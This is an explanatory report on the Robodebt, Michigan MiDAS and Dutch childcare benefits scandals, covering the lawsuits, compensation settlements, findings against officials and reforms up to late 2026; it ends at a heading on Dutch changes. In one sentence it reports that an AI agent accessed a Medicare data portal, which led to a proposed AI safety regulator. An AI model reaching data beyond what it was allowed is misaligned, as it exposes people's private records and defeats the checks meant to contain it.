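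Withdrawn appeals are worth counting separately, with a note of who withdrew and why. In the Dutch district courts, 21.2 per cent of childcare benefit appeals were withdrawn before the hearing and another 5.1 per cent at or after it. Schuurmans (2021), a law professor at Leiden and a deputy judge in Rotterdam, was shocked by these figures. Some parents will have withdrawn because the tax administration conceded, and others because they gave up. When an agency concedes just before a hearing, the overseer should record a loss for the agency. Otherwise the agency can improve its figures by conceding every case it expects to lose.

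The reasons an agency loses cases matter as much as the number of losses. When tribunals keep overturning decisions for the same reason, the rule is probably wrong, whereas varied reasons may point to careless staff. An overseer who had asked DHS for its last 50 defeats would have read about averaging repeatedly. If the overseer had then asked how DHS responded to those defeats, it would have learned that DHS had neither appealed nor changed anything.

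In the Netherlands the reversal rate would have been falsely reassuring, because the Division, the highest court for these cases, agreed with the tax administration. The gap between the amount parents could not prove and the amount they had to repay was a better warning, and anyone could have calculated it from the case files. Another warning was that the lower court in Rotterdam kept ruling the other way. Its judges had put their objection to the Division in writing by February 2014, more than five and a half years before the Division adopted the rule they were already using.

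## How the schemes were stopped, and who was held responsible

DHS lost hundreds of tribunal appeals without changing Robodebt, then abandoned income averaging eight days before a Federal Court judge declared one woman's debt invalid. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings four months after claimants and a trade union sued agency officials. In the Netherlands, the highest court sided with the tax administration until late 2019. Ministers admitted that the state had wronged parents mainly because of the work of a lawyer, two journalists and two MPs.

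All three governments have since repaid or compensated many of the victims. They have disciplined very few officials, and nobody has gone to prison.

### From the first clear warning to the end

| Practice | Early clear warning | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging in Robodebt | DSS's lawyers, late 2014 | November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | The head of the tax administration to the state secretary, October 2012 | October 2019 | 7 years |
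| Refusal to compensate the CAF 11 parents | Sandra Palmen's memo, March 2017 | December 2019 | 2 years 9 months |
| Automatic fraud findings in MiDAS | A federal lawsuit, April 2015 | August 2015 | 4 months |

Michigan's response looks quick partly because it is measured from the lawsuit, which came late. By then, in April 2015, the agency had been using the software to accuse people for 18 months and had already resisted warnings from its own staff. In Australia, the warning came before the scheme had raised any debts.

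DHS could also have stopped a year sooner. Lawyers Weekly quotes the Royal Commission's view that if DSS had passed on the Clayton Utz draft in August 2018, DHS should have gone to the Solicitor-General then. It did so in August 2019, after two recipients had sued.

### The Masterton and Amato cases

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, saw calls for help from people with Robodebt letters rise by 300 per cent, which gave it many clients to choose from for a test case. Its first test case was for Madeleine Masterton, who had worked part-time as a student. In June 2018 DHS raised a debt of A$3,725.04 against her and added the 10 per cent penalty. Her lawyers went to the Federal Court in February 2019. Within a week, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), DHS had cut the debt to A$602.87. It then recalculated again, this time without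 averaging, and found that she owed nothing. The government argued that without a debt the court had nothing to decide.

Emails shown to the Royal Commission indicate that officials chose to recalculate Masterton's debt from her actual income rather than let the test case proceed (InDaily, *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt*, 2022). Any agency can do the same when a single claimant sues, because cancelling one debt costs a few thousand dollars and leaves the method in place.

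Her lawyers responded by filing another case in June, for Deanna Amato, a local government worker. Amato had gone from full-time to casual work when she began studying, and had received a student payment for six fortnights between April and June 2012. Averaging her income over the year overstated her earnings in those fortnights almost fourfold. DHS sent eight letters to an address she had left, and she learned of the debt only when DHS took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) puts the debt at A$2,754, but the organisation's later account puts it at A$3,215.38.

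After she sued, DHS used its legal powers to get her payslips from her employer. The payslips showed that DHS had overpaid her by A$1.48, which it waived. But according to calculations later obtained through a freedom of information request, DHS had underpaid her by just over A$480.

DHS could not end this case so easily, probably because it had already taken Amato's money and she could claim interest on it, which came to A$92. Her lawyers filed their arguments on 11 November 2019. On 19 November news broke that DHS would no longer raise debts from averages alone. Six days later the government conceded the case in a letter to the court, and on 27 November Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to.

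According to notes attached to the orders, DHS had no evidence that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, and her own reports were evidence that she had not. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore irrational in law, and the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful too.

The government settled because it had no respectable defence left. The Solicitor-General had advised in September that averaging alone could not support a debt. Renée Leon, the DHS secretary, testified that her minister, Stuart Robert, dismissed this opinion, but InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) reports his denial. Settling also meant that officials did not have to explain the method at the hearing due that December.

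### Refunds and the settlement of 2021

The government announced refunds on 29 May 2020, six months after it had conceded the Amato case. The delay was partly because DHS had never recorded which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to check file by file. Manthorpe (2021), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, concluded in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* that the agency should have frozen recovery of all the scheme's debts while it checked. Instead it kept collecting some of them, including debts where the person had "agreed" to an averaged figure. In April 2021 the agency still had no solution for people whose averaged debts the tribunal had confirmed on appeal. Manthorpe again did not address whether averaging was lawful, this time because other people were litigating the question.

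On 19 November 2019, the day DHS changed course, the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action in the name of Katherine Prygodicz and others. The suit claimed that the government had unjustly enriched itself and had been negligent. The parties settled a year later for A$112 million, including legal costs, and the Federal Court approved the deal in June 2021. The A$1.8 billion settlement figure in news reports also includes the cancelled and refunded debts.

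The A$112 million was essentially interest. The government had already refunded A$707.9 million by the time of the settlement, so the claimants' best remaining argument was that it had had the use of their money. The court approved A$8.4 million of the settlement for legal costs, and about 394,000 people shared the rest, receiving an average of roughly A$260 each and nothing for distress. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judge, Murphy (2021), thought the negligence claim was weak and doubted that the government owed recipients a duty of care. About 202,000 others got no money because DHS had assessed their debts mainly from payslips and bank statements, but they still lost their right to sue under the settlement.

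The court also declared, for everyone in the class action, that a debt was invalid if DHS had relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence of a steady income. The ruling came 19 months after the scheme had stopped and was the first to settle whether such debts were valid across the whole scheme.

Murphy called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration, but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that, given a choice between a conspiracy and a "stuff-up", one should usually choose the stuff-up. That was sensible given the documents he had. But he did not have the Solicitor-General's opinion or the 2014 advice, which would have supported a different conclusion, and the full record became public only through a Royal Commission.

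### The settlement of 2025

The Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the government had not produced in the class action. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement because they wanted to claim misfeasance in public office. To prove misfeasance, a claimant has to show that an official acted beyond their powers, knew or was recklessly indifferent to this, and knew or did not care that someone would probably be harmed.

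The parties agreed to settle at mediation in July 2025, a month before the appeal hearing. The government would pay A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to administer it and A$13.5 million in legal costs, on top of the earlier A$112 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the settlement the largest from a class action in Australian history and blamed the previous government's policies.

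The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. In his judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) wrote that the hard part of a trial would have been proving what individual officials knew. He thought that the case was stronger for 2017 to 2019 than for 2015, and that if officials had committed misfeasance, holding the government liable for them would have been easy. Because the case settled, no judge has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

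| Who can claim | Fixed payment | Individual assessment instead |
|---|---|---|
| People who repaid an averaged debt and owed nothing, or less than they repaid | A$1,750, no further proof | Proven losses, with up to A$20,000 for distress linked to financial or physical harm and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness |
| People who repaid nothing, or no more than they really owed | A$1,000, if they show that the debt caused them loss | The same |
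| People close to someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to, if they became psychiatrically ill as a result | None | Assessment only |

Bereaved people had no claim under the 2021 settlement. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected to Robodebts. Courts can also award aggravated damages, which compensate for especially offensive conduct, and the new scheme does not limit them.

This time people had to register for payment, which they did not have to do in 2021. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, fewer than a third of the 433,000 with averaged debts. One objector told the court that the people most in need were the least likely to understand that they had to register. The government had seen this problem before, when people failed to answer its letters about the debts. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government.

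Gordon Legal was due to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026. In September, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments from certain rules, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. The remaining dispute is over the commission for Omni Bridgeway, which helped finance the appeal. The company wanted A$71 million from the compensation, and the judge allowed A$35 million. Omni Bridgeway is challenging that decision, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

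### Michigan's three lawsuits

Lawyers for Michigan's claimants sued in federal and state courts, and each of the three main cases established something different.

In *Zynda*, the federal lawsuit of April 2015, individual claimants and the United Auto Workers union sought to change the agency's procedure, arguing that it was taking people's property without due process. In July the Detroit weekly Metro Times published Ryan Felton's long investigation into the accusations, and in August the agency ended automatic findings. Nobody can say how much the lawsuit contributed, because the agency was also losing appeals and facing questions from the US Department of Labor. The parties settled in early 2017. The state agreed to review the old findings, to stop collecting money while it did so and to keep people in charge of fraud decisions. The settlement made the agency's voluntary changes enforceable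 in court, but it did not compensate people for what they had been through.

In *Bauserman*, filed in a state court in September 2015, claimants sought money from the state. The agency had seized tax refunds from Grant Bauserman and others over fraud they had not committed. Michigan gives people six months to notify the state of such a claim, and the state argued that the six months began when it sent the fraud finding. On that reading, someone who never saw the finding could run out of time to sue before the state took anything. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the period began when people lost their money. In July 2022 it held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for a breach of the due process clause in Michigan's constitution, even though no statute provided for such claims.

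The $20 million settlement followed three months later. It covered only the roughly 3,000 people from whom the state had taken money, which works out at about $6,700 each before legal fees. The agency had separately refunded about $21 million. People falsely accused of fraud who had paid nothing could not claim, even if the accusation had disrupted their sleep or hurt their job applications.

The plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, filed in federal court in 2017, sought damages from individual officials and the companies behind MiDAS. American officials have qualified immunity, so they don't have to pay damages unless they broke a rule that the law had already clearly established. In 2019 a federal appeal court allowed the case to continue because it held that the right to notice and a hearing before losing property was clearly established. In 2023, after the evidence had been gathered, the same court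 ruled for the officials who were still defendants, though it did not find that the automatic accusations had been lawful. It was difficult to connect any one official's acts to a clear breach because many people had each contributed a part of the system.

The contractors were FAST Enterprises, SAS Institute and CSG Government Solutions. The US constitution restrains governments and applies to a private company only when it acts for one, so it was open to question whether it applied to the contractors. The litigation ended without a court ordering any of them to pay damages. Taxpayers therefore bore the known cost of the settlements in Michigan, as they did in Australia.

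### The lawyer, the reporters and the Dutch cabinet

Eva González Pérez represented many of the CAF 11 parents from 2014. She was married to the owner of the childminding agency they used, which gave the tax administration a reason to discount what she said. The marriage also let her see that officials had stopped everyone's benefit at once and were asking all of them for the same papers, which no parent could tell from their own letters alone.

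She took the matter to court, to the National Ombudsman and to MPs. From September 2018 Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported on it, using parents' files and internal documents. Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten then asked questions in the House based on the reporting, and the government's answers gave the journalists more to check. By 2019 an incomplete answer to the House was likely to be reported in the news, whereas in 2017 it could have passed unnoticed.

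Menno Snel, the state secretary, conceded in June 2019 that the tax administration had treated the CAF 11 parents wrongly, and asked a committee under Piet Hein Donner for advice. On 14 November the committee reported that the tax administration had shown "institutional bias", because its working method started from the assumption that the parents were in the wrong and left them almost no chance to prove otherwise. The committee recommended compensation. Because it blamed the method, the government could pay without first proving that a particular official had acted in bad faith.

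In December the tax administration gave parents copies of their own files with many pages blacked out. Snel resigned that month after losing the confidence of much of the House. The parliamentary report *Unprecedented injustice* appeared a year later, and on 15 January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned.

### Who received Dutch compensation

The Dutch government at first expected a few thousand victims. To avoid years of individual assessments, it decided in December 2020 to pay every recognised victim at least €30,000. About 70,000 people applied, and 44,000 have received compensation.

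The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the parents compensated as victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were not really victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved, along with internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, their compensation would total €600 million or more.

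The dispute is about whether the tax administration sent parents a letter before stopping their benefit. The government treated stopping a benefit without a letter as proof of bias, because the parent had no chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that records showed many of these parents had been sent one. NRC's sources said successive state secretaries knew of the records and would not let staff use them. Earlier in 2026 the government's internal auditors confirmed that the records existed and were accurate. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents because it assumed the records were incomplete.

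The auditors' finding makes the report hard to dismiss, but the figure of 20,000 is less certain. A letter in the records shows that the tax administration sent it, but doesn't show that the parent was treated fairly, since the same parent might still have had to repay a year's benefit over a missing receipt. Paying without checking was defensible in 2020, when families had waited for years and had little reason to trust the tax administration. Ignoring good records after staff had pointed them out was harder to defend, and the tax administration had made a similar mistake when it pursued the parents.

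### What litigants and reporters had that official bodies lacked

Official bodies often had the same evidence. The Ombudsman's six case studies in 2017 showed false debts as clearly as Amato's payslips did, and Carney's tribunal rulings made much the same legal argument her lawyers later used. But her case also had a hearing date, so the government had to either defend averaging before a judge, whose ruling would be public, or give it up. An ombudsman's draft report didn't create that pressure, because DHS could negotiate the wording.

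The lawyers and journalists also did not depend on the agency's account. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked DHS and DSS whether averaging was lawful and accepted a false explanation. Victoria Legal Aid had no reason to accept one because it was trying to win its client's case. Newspapers need sources, but they do not need to stay on good terms with the tax administration to investigate the next complaint.

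Neither courts nor reporters are a reliable substitute for an official check. Masterton's case shows how easily a government can leave a court with nothing to decide. Murphy thought the class action was possible only because Gordon Legal agreed to charge nothing unless it won, and to pay any costs awarded against its clients if it lost. Journalists had been describing false Robodebts since December 2016, and volunteers had collected hundreds more under the name #NotMyDebt, but DHS adjusted the scheme and carried on. In the Netherlands, early test cases against the all-or-nothing rule repeatedly lost.

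Litigants also struggled to find out who knew what. According to Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, asked in the Australian parliament, Senate inquiries had been unable to get the March 2019 advice that Masterton was likely to win, and it became public only through the Royal Commission.

### The Public Service Commissioner's findings of 2024

The Australian Public Service Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, investigated 16 current and former officials for breaches of the public service's code of conduct. In September 2024 he reported that 12 of them had broken it 97 times in total. He named two of the 12, both former secretaries of DHS.

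Kathryn Campbell had committed 12 breaches. She had failed to seek legal advice, to respond adequately to public criticism and whistleblower complaints, and to inform her minister. She had also created a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme. According to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report*, de Brouwer found that she had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or should have known, that the debts might be wrong. Renée Leon had committed 13 breaches, including misrepresenting the department's legal position and taking too long to tell her minister about advice on whether the scheme was lawful.

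Leon said she was disappointed with how the Commissioner had reached his decision, and proud of having helped to end Robodebt. She has a point, because the count of breaches makes her look slightly worse than Campbell, under whom the scheme began and who passed up the chance to get outside advice in 2017. Leon did get the opinion that ended the scheme, but then waited five weeks to give it to the minister, while DHS kept raising debts.

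Four people who still worked in the public service received penalties ranging from reprimands to fines and demotions. Australia had no system for penalising those who had left, so an official could avoid any sanction by retiring before the investigators finished. The most senior people involved had mostly left. Campbell had gone on to head the foreign ministry and then to a senior defence post, which she resigned from in July 2023. Leon was by then running a university.

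### The anti-corruption commission changes its mind

Holmes referred six people to the NACC on 6 July 2023, five days after it opened. The referrals were in a chapter of her report that stayed sealed to avoid prejudicing future trials. In June 2024 the NACC announced that it would not investigate the six people. It argued that the Royal Commission had already examined the events thoroughly, that significant new evidence was unlikely, and that a second inquiry might contradict the first.

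Hundreds of people complained to the Inspector who oversees the NACC. She found that the decision was flawed because the NACC's head, Paul Brereton, had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. He had delegated the decision to a deputy but stayed involved in the discussions. In December 2024 the NACC brought in Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, to reconsider it. He concluded that every referral involved possible corruption and that the public interest required an investigation, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

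The National Anti-Corruption Commission began its investigation on 4 April 2025, 21 months after the referral. Deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour led it, with Nettle as her chief adviser, according to Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. She took evidence in private from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026 the commission found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared Scott Morrison, Kathryn Campbell, Annette Musolino and Catherine Halbert. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors.

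There was no prosecution partly because prosecutors could not use the most important admissions against the people who made them. The NACC can make people answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, but those answers generally cannot be used against them in a criminal trial.

Critics thought the result far too lenient. The Point reported that Penny Allman-Payne, a Greens senator, called it "a slap on the wrist" and said the scheme's architects had escaped. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017 even though she had agreed to a payment plan, and she found the result disappointing but not surprising. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, welcomed the findings but wanted the NACC to be able to hold public hearings whenever they are in the public interest.

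The NACC's defence is that it only had to decide whether six people had acted corruptly at particular moments in 2015, 2017 and 2018. Someone can do great damage through carelessness or deference without being corrupt, so this is a fair answer to the complaint that it cleared four of them, but it does not excuse the delay. The NACC refused to investigate in 2024 because it expected to find little new, yet its investigation later found that two senior officials had deliberately misled others. It was right, though, that its conclusions might contradict the Royal Commission's. They did so on Morrison and Musolino, and the public now has two official accounts of what they did.

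The government released the sealed chapter the day after the NACC's findings became public. It showed that Holmes had also sent matters to the federal police, a legal professional body, the Public Service Commissioner and department heads. Rowland told parliament that all these investigations were over. None had led to a criminal conviction. Morrison, Tudge, Porter and Robert had all left parliament by early 2024, without any formal penalty for their part in the scheme.

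### What happened to Dutch and Michigan officials

Dutch politicians faced political consequences, though for most of them these were minor. The cabinet resigned two months before an election that was already due. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, won the election, governed until 2024 and then became head of NATO. Lodewijk Asscher gave up the leadership of the Labour Party, and Eric Wiebes left the government immediately.

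The Ministry of Finance reported its own tax administration to prosecutors in May 2020 over possible discrimination and extortion by officials. In January 2021 the prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. Parents also tried to have five current and former ministers and state secretaries prosecuted, but under Dutch law only the government or the House of Representatives can order a prosecution for offences committed in those posts, and neither did. Jaap Uijlenbroek, the head of the tax administration, left his post in early 2020 as the government prepared to split up the organisation. Palmen's managers, who had set aside her memo, faced no public disciplinary findings like those in Australia.

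Michigan moved the unemployment agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to another job in January 2017, a month after the agency admitted that 93 per cent of the first batch of automated findings were wrong. Governor Rick Snyder served out his term. The state never held an inquiry that could question officials under oath about who approved the rule on unanswered questionnaires, so the public still does not know who was responsible for it.

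## What the inquiries recommended, and what was done by December 2026

Australia has made it harder for departments to hide evidence from the Ombudsman and to keep tribunal defeats private. It still has no general law on automated decisions and no body responsible for checking them. The Netherlands softened its benefits law in 2020, but the constitutional changes its parliamentary inquiry recommended in 2024 have not passed. Michigan held no comparable inquiry, but its legislature required human review of fraud findings and cut the penalties.

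The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists 57 recommendations, but the government counts 56 and treats the last as a "closing observation". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) accepts the 56, some only in principle, and rejects the last, which would have ended the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information law. The government argued that ministers must be able to speak frankly in private. That is a good reason to protect ministers' discussions, but a weak one for withholding a description of how a department will calculate debts.

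A year later the Australian Government said in its *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* that it had fully implemented 28 recommendations. Its *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* reported that Services Australia had carried out 25 of the 26 assigned to it and partly completed the last, on its data matching with the tax office. The Australian Council of Social Service objected in 2025 in *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*. The government's totals are not very informative, since a training course for lawyers counts as much as a law on automation.

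### The duty to assist the Ombudsman

In 2017 DSS and DHS withheld legal advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The Royal Commission asked for two changes in response. Parliament enacted both in February 2025 through the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*, which the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) lists as in force.

Under the first change, the head of an agency must ensure that the agency uses its best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and every member of staff must do the same in their own work. An official who fails to do so may breach the public service's code of conduct. The Royal Commission had proposed the duty only for investigations, but the government extended it to preliminary inquiries and to checks on whether an agency has carried out earlier recommendations. That extension would have mattered in 2018,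 when the Ombudsman's office was following up its first report and DSS had the unfavourable Clayton Utz draft.

The second change lets the Ombudsman's investigators search an agency's electronic records themselves, including remotely, and copy what they find. Failing to give them reasonable help is an offence. An agency may refuse remote access if that would seriously endanger the security of its records or systems, but investigators can then inspect the records in person.

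With this power, the 2017 investigators could have searched DSS's files for "averaging" and found the original 2014 advice with the lawyers' instructions, instead of relying on the document DSS had assembled for them. At DHS they might have found the comparison of averaged and manually calculated debts, which they did not know existed. A formal notice demanding documents is less useful for finding such material because investigators must first describe the documents they want.

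The agency might still try to decide what investigators can see. According to the explanatory memorandum, the government expected agencies to partition their systems so that the Ombudsman saw only relevant material. Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, told a Senate committee that his office had to judge what was relevant, and the committee recommended that the government consider making this clearer. The office must also announce a search in advance, according to the Parliament of Australia's report on the bill.

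Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, called the changes piecemeal because the Ombudsman still cannot settle a complaint by a binding decision. It argued that the office is effective only if the Ombudsman is tough and the agency is willing to reconsider. Matthew Groves, a law professor, replied that the bill was a small, sensible part of a larger set of reforms. He hoped the duty would lead officials to consider whether they should show an investigator anything more.

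Groves is right about how the Act would have changed DSS's position in 2017, but Civil Liberties Australia's objection is harder to answer when it comes to the Ombudsman's own conduct. That year his office left the unsettled question of legality out of its report and did not use its compulsory powers. Anderson expects to use remote access only when necessary, so investigators will still have to notice that an agency is being evasive and decide to act.

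The Royal Commission also wanted each department's legal division to oversee replies to the Ombudsman's own-motion investigations. The government accepted this only in principle, because the legal division might itself be under investigation. The objection was reasonable, since DHS's chief counsel had failed to ensure that the Ombudsman received two of her lawyers' documents. The government promised instead that nobody directly involved in a matter would lead or oversee the reply.

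### Legal advice in budget proposals

The 2015 Cabinet paper on Robodebt said the measure needed no legislation, although DSS's lawyers had advised that it probably did. The Royal Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, as distinct from authority to spend money. The government accepted this and added that a department must say if it does not yet know. A proposal must also identify the legal advice obtained, who gave it and the risks it covers, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it.

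The government did not accept that departments should attach the full advice, because it thought short summaries would help ministers more. Ministers dealing with dozens of proposals will rarely read a long legal opinion. But the one-sentence summary Scott Morrison received in February 2015 did not explain that averaging was the problem, so nothing in it contradicted the later assurance that officials had fixed the proposal. Departments could attach both a summary for ministers and the full advice for the officials who brief them.

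These rules also do not require anyone to obtain legal advice. In 2015, DHS could truthfully have written that it had none of its own and that the Australian Government Solicitor had reviewed nothing. That would at least have given the Department of Finance, which opposed the measure, a reason to ask for an opinion.

Two more recommendations, had they been in force, could have exposed income averaging without a lawyer's involvement. DSS and Services Australia must now document the assumptions behind the savings they expect from a compliance measure and give them to Finance to test. A Finance official who asked how DHS would carry out so many reviews with its existing staff would soon have learned about the averaging, if DHS had answered honestly.

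### Rules for government lawyers

The Royal Commission made 13 recommendations about government lawyers, and the government accepted all of them. The table groups the main ones.

| Recommendations | Change | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 19.1 | The Australian Government Solicitor helps choose the chief counsel of DSS and Services Australia | The chief counsel still works for the head of the department |
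| 19.2 to 19.4 | Both departments set standards for their lawyers and train them in professional independence | Training gives little protection to a lawyer whose superior wants another answer |
| 19.5 and 19.6 | Staff must finalise draft advice or record why they will not | A recorded excuse still leaves the advice unfinished |
| 19.8, 19.9 and 19.11 | The Office of Legal Services Coordination (OLSC) gets more money, gives more guidance and records its inquiries | It still cannot compel an agency to answer |
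| 19.10 and 19.13 | DSS and Services Australia must consult each other and share relevant legal advice | An official can still decide that an advice is not relevant |
| 19.12 | Chief counsel must ensure that their agencies follow the Legal Services Directions | This depends on the same person who may have given the poor advice |

The rule on drafts is probably the most useful of these. Under the Royal Commission's three-month limit, someone at DSS would have had until 14 November 2018 to ask for the final version of the Clayton Utz draft or write down a reason for not wanting it.

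The government's version was looser. In 2023 it said that Services Australia's lawyers "ordinarily" had to finalise drafts and file a note if this was not practicable, while DSS had to finalise them as soon as practicable. Its account mentioned no deadline. Kristin Lumley was still asking her superiors about the draft in December 2018, and she would not have known from an "as soon as practicable" rule when to go above them.

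The OLSC received A$5.2 million over the budget period and A$1.1 million a year after that, partly for extra staff. It will now have a record of calls like the disputed one to DHS in 2017, though a record of that call might not have changed DHS's answer.

### Published rulings and the Administrative Review Council

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose first-level rulings against Robodebt had stayed private. The new tribunal must publish decisions that contain a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. Terry Carney's 2017 rulings would have met that test, and other recipients could have cited them.

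The tribunal's president can also send a case that raises a wider issue to a panel of senior members, whose rulings other members (apart from judges) must take into account. The tribunal's leaders can refer a systemic problem to ministers, heads of departments or the revived Administrative Review Council. The agency concerned then has three months to tell the council what it has done about the problem. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, considers this a large improvement but points out that nothing guarantees the agency will fix the problem.

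He worries mainly that the tribunal may never see the problem. He calculates that only one in 2,000 Robodebts reached it. The Royal Commission's count of tribunal decisions on averaging works out to about one for every 1,500 of the 794,000 false debts. Publishing these decisions makes each one more useful but does not increase their number.

People on benefits still need an internal review before they can appeal, and the department allows itself 49 days to do it. They also need a formal decision to appeal against. During Robodebt, DHS delayed or avoided making one, which kept people arguing with the department. In 2024 the Attorney-General's Department acknowledged that the legal meaning of "decision" might be too narrow for automated systems, but the government had not widened it when Carney wrote.

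### The automation law that Australia has not passed

The Royal Commission made two recommendations specifically on automation. The first was a consistent legal framework, under which people could seek review of automated decisions, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The second was a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Commission asked the government only to "consider" each of these, and the government accepted both recommendations in the same terms, so it could claim to have carried them out without passing a law or creating the body.

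It did start work on the first. From November 2024 to January 2025 it consulted the public, spoke to 46 interested people and organisations and received over 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). The consultation paper did not cover who would enforce the new rules, an omission Carney (2026) criticised in *Australian Social Services Scandals*. In December 2025 the government dropped an earlier proposal for general AI legislation in its National AI Plan, and Carney doubted that the consultation would lead to much.

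In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework "to better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) gives the date of the announcement as 20 July. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* contains no deadline or draft bill. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, noted that the Royal Commission had recommended the same thing in July 2023.

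In November 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent had accessed a Medicare data portal (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). A regulator for AI might do nothing about another Robodebt, because neither Robodebt's income averaging nor MiDAS's rule on unreturned questionnaires needed AI. It could miss such systems unless its powers cover simple formulas as well as machine learning.

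New rules under the Privacy Act were due to start on 10 December 2026. Organisations would have to disclose in their privacy policies if their computer programs use personal information to make significant decisions about people, or to do something closely connected with making them, but would not have to reveal how the programs work. In 2016 DHS could have met such a rule with a sentence about using tax data to review past payments, and few readers would have guessed that the department was averaging their income.

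In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a check of 23 agencies legally allowed to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so, and none had published a policy or guidelines on how they used automation, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists it as before parliament that day. The bill would require agencies to be open about where they use automation, let staff override it in high-risk decisions, and offer a fast review, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Agencies would also have to assess the risks before automating and, with some exceptions, could not automate decisions that call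 for discretion. The bill cannot pass the House of Representatives without votes from the governing Labor Party, which has a majority there.

A serious risk assessment under Chaney's bill would probably have caught the online version of Robodebt, because it would have had to cover people who did not reply. The right to override would have helped less, because DHS staff who raised debts by hand followed the same instructions as the computer. A law on automation needs to cover the formula whether a person or a computer applies it. Otherwise, an agency can avoid the law by having an employee approve each result.

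### New automation in aged care and disability support

While the government was considering a framework, it expanded its use of automation in aged care. In November 2025 it made the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for deciding how much publicly funded support older Australians receive. A human assessor collects the information, and the tool assigns a funding level. Assessors could not override it. iTnews reported that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support.

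The department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time a Senate inquiry heard evidence on the tool. In April 2026 the Ombudsman's office confirmed that it was investigating complaints. The Senate then passed a bill, against the government's wishes, that would require the tool to support the assessor's professional judgement and not replace it. By September the government had produced its own fix, but Kate Chaney MP objected that it applied only to "clearly incorrect" results.

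The Ombudsman's office confirmed its aged care investigation about five months after the tool became compulsory. That was not obviously faster than its response to Robodebt, which it began investigating about four months after DHS started sending 20,000 letters a week. Senators acted much more forcefully than in 2017, when a committee only recommended suspending Robodebt. The aged care problem was also easier to understand, because an assessor who has met a frail woman and cannot correct an obviously wrong result can explain in a minute what happened.

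The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled Australians, is also moving towards automation. The agency that runs it planned to begin trials in mid-2026 of a new assessment tool for setting people's budgets, and has tested using Microsoft's Copilot to draft budgets that staff then consider. A 2026 government bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that people would find it harder to get an automated decision reviewed.

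Robodebt was unlawful because the law required evidence that an average did not provide, and this bill could remove that ground for challenge. If an act of parliament expressly allows a computer to make the judgement, a claimant may be able to show that the result is absurd but not that it is unlawful. Carney imagines a scheme identical to Robodebt except that it is lawful, and doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended it under the old system of checks.

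### What the Netherlands changed

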